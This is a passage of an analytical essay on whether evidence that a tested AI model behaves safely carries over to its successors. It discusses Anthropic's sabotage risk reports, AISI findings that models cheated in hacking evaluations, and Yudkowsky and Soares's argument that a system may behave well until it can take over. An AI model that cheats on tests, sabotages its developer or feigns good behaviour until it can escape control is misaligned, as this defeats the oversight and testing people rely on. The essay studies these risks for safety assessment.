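A test result showing safe behaviour is about the model that was tested. To draw a conclusion about the next release, the developer has to add a premise about how the two models are related.

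| Premise about the new model | Conclusion about its rate of incidents |
|---|---|
| None | It could be anything from 0% to 100% |
| Its rate is no higher than the tested model's | Below about 1% |
| Its rate is at most 4.6 times as high, the ratio of Astra to Sol in AISI's test | Below about 4.6% |
| Its rate is at most 30 times as high, the effect of AISI's change in wording | Below about 30% |

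More runs on the old model would help only if one of the lower three premises were true. With a factor of 4.6, the developer would need about 1,390 clean runs on the old model to claim a rate below 1% for the new one. Testing the new model 300 times would be simpler, and it supports the same claim without any premise about how the models are related. A developer who is only 90% sure that the new model is no worse can use the engineers' bound for a replaced system. If the developer treats the 95% as a degree of belief, the bound gives at least 0.95 + 0.90 − 1 = 85% confidence in the 1% limit.

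Even for the tested model, 1% may be far too high. Over a million tasks, a rate just under 1% would mean nearly 10,000 incidents.

### How Anthropic argues from earlier models

Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* put the risk of Claude Opus 4 acting against its developer at very low but not completely negligible. The company was moderately confident that the model had no consistent and coherent dangerous goals, and that it could not reliably carry out complicated sabotage without anyone noticing. Anthropic did not think these two general claims were enough, so it also examined particular ways the model might do harm.

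A stronger model may be able to do what Opus 4 could not, so Anthropic has to establish the claim about ability again for each major release. If models keep improving, that claim will eventually be false, and the argument will then have to rely on the model's goals and on outside safeguards such as monitoring. Claims about goals are claims about propensity, which carry over least reliably.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 uses an earlier model more directly, by comparing Opus 5 with Claude Fable 5. Arguing from that comparison that Opus 5 is also low-risk requires something like these five premises.

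| Premise | Did anyone test it on Opus 5? |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 poses very low alignment risk | No, the evidence is about Fable 5 |
| Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5 | Yes |
| A model that is no more capable overall is no better at the things that would make misalignment dangerous | An overall comparison can't test this |
| Opus 5 is no more inclined than Fable 5 to act against its developer's intentions | Partly, because direct tests found no new concerning alignment properties |
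| People will use Opus 5 with similar access and safeguards | No, this depends on how Anthropic and its customers deploy it |

The argument depends mostly on the claim about inclination. Anthropic tested that claim on the new model, which is much better than inferring it from Fable 5's record. Still, "no new concerning properties" means none in the situations Anthropic tried. A developer that had only OpenAI's honeypot result could have said the same of Astra, but AISI's test found a property that Sol showed much less often.

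The comparison with Fable 5 is still useful if the direct tests missed a bad tendency in Opus 5. If Opus 5 is no better than Fable 5 at the relevant tasks, it could probably do no more damage than a Fable 5 with the same tendency. But Anthropic judged Fable 5's risk very low partly on evidence of how Fable 5 behaves. The company can't apply that judgement to a model that behaves worse, unless limited ability and safeguards alone would have kept the risk low.

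A new model can also compare unfavourably with earlier ones, as Claude Sonnet 5 did on alignment risk. A developer that reports such a result is at least not assuming that a new model is safe because earlier models in the same family were.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on the missing condition

The discussion so far assumes that good enough tests of the next model would show whether safe behaviour carries over to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reject this assumption for the case they care about most, an AI system strong enough to take over the world. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that evidence from systems too weak to do so cannot settle how such a system would behave.

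Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a weak system has reasons to behave well, or no opportunity to behave badly, whatever its ultimate aims. Developers will retrain it or switch it off if it causes trouble. Those reasons would no longer apply to a system that could defeat any attempt to stop it. Testers can't safely create that condition, because it requires a model that really could take over, and the test itself would then be dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach to repair after launch. With AI, they think, nobody would survive to learn from the failure.

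Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that safe behaviour may not carry over even if the weak system isn't pretending, because training produces drives that match the developer's wishes only in the circumstances of training. Evolution gave humans a taste for sweetness because sweet foods supplied energy. Humans then invented sweeteners with almost no calories, which satisfy the taste without supplying the energy. Their preferences didn't have to change, because they had gained an option their ancestors lacked. A study of those ancestors' diets would not have revealed what later humans would do with that option.

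This is another version of Goodman's riddle, since "behaves well" and "behaves well until it can take over" fit the same test results. Goodman's change of colour was arbitrary, but here there is a proposed reason for the timing. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a line of models would turn on its developers once it could. If such models would be certain to pass every earlier test, then by Bayes's theorem passing is no evidence against the possibility, and the figure does not fall below 20% however many generations pass.

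An opponent could redo this calculation assuming that each generation of such a line had a 50% chance of showing dangerous tendencies in testing, and that a trustworthy line never fails. Four clean generations would then lower the 20% to 1.5%. The result therefore depends heavily on whether dangerous tendencies appear early. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that weak models are the most likely to reveal them, so the chance of detection may fall as the danger rises.

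### The case for gradual change

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the AI researcher Paul Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people must get alignment right on the first attempt that really matters. But he rejects the claim that they can't learn anything useful from experiments and failures before then, and he thinks Yudkowsky conflates the two claims.

People who share this view expect ability to grow through many intermediate models. The ability to take over would develop gradually because it combines skills, such as breaking into computers, deceiving people and acquiring money, that a model can have to varying degrees. Researchers can study what a model does when it first becomes able to deceive a reviewer or get out of a test environment, long before it could do anything irreversible. They can also build imitations of the tempting situation, as OpenAI did with its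 planted system. If they predict how the next model will behave, check the prediction and correct their methods, they will have a record of how well their predictions carry from one model to the next by the time the stakes are highest.

The events of 2026 give this view some support. AISI turned real incidents into a test that revealed a problem in the next model, and said that information from past incidents was valuable for assessing behaviour. OpenAI noticed that GPT-6.1 Astra had got worse and did not release it. Some dangerous tendencies were also visible earlier, on a small scale. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports AISI's finding that every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time in hacking evaluations, including Sol in 12.6% of tests.

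But the gradual view justifies less than developers may want. In these cases evaluators learned about each new model by testing it, and the previous model's rates would have predicted its behaviour poorly. Gradual change doesn't make a long chain of inferences safe either, because small changes add up, as small increases in effective compute do. If the rate of a behaviour at most doubles with each release, it can still rise about a thousandfold over ten releases. Evaluators can use a predecessor's failures to decide where to look, but they can't assume that looking elsewhere is unnecessary. AISI warned that a full assessment also requires finding kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown, which it called an open technical question.

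Yudkowsky and Soares can accept everything that happened in 2026, because none of these models could have taken over, and their claim is about the step to a model that could. Nobody has observed that step, but their reasoning can still be tested on a smaller scale. They expect behaviour to change because the system gains options it never had before, and researchers can already observe what models do when they gain lesser new options.

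The gradual view would gain support if researchers published forecasts of the next model's behaviour before testing it, including in situations no earlier model could reach, and the forecasts proved accurate over several releases. It would also gain support if models behaved the same when experimenters made a test more or less realistic. Yudkowsky and Soares's view would gain support if models that had behaved well in every test began to misbehave as soon as a new option became available, and earlier models had shown no sign of this. Their view would also gain support if successive models did better and better in tests but caused more incidents in comparable real use.

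The Hugging Face attack does not clearly favour either side. Agents with a new level of skill did something that no earlier OpenAI model is known to have done on that scale, which is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. Cheating in hacking tests was also common among weaker models, which fits the gradual view. But AISI published that finding after the attack, so it does not show that anyone used the gradual view to predict the attack.
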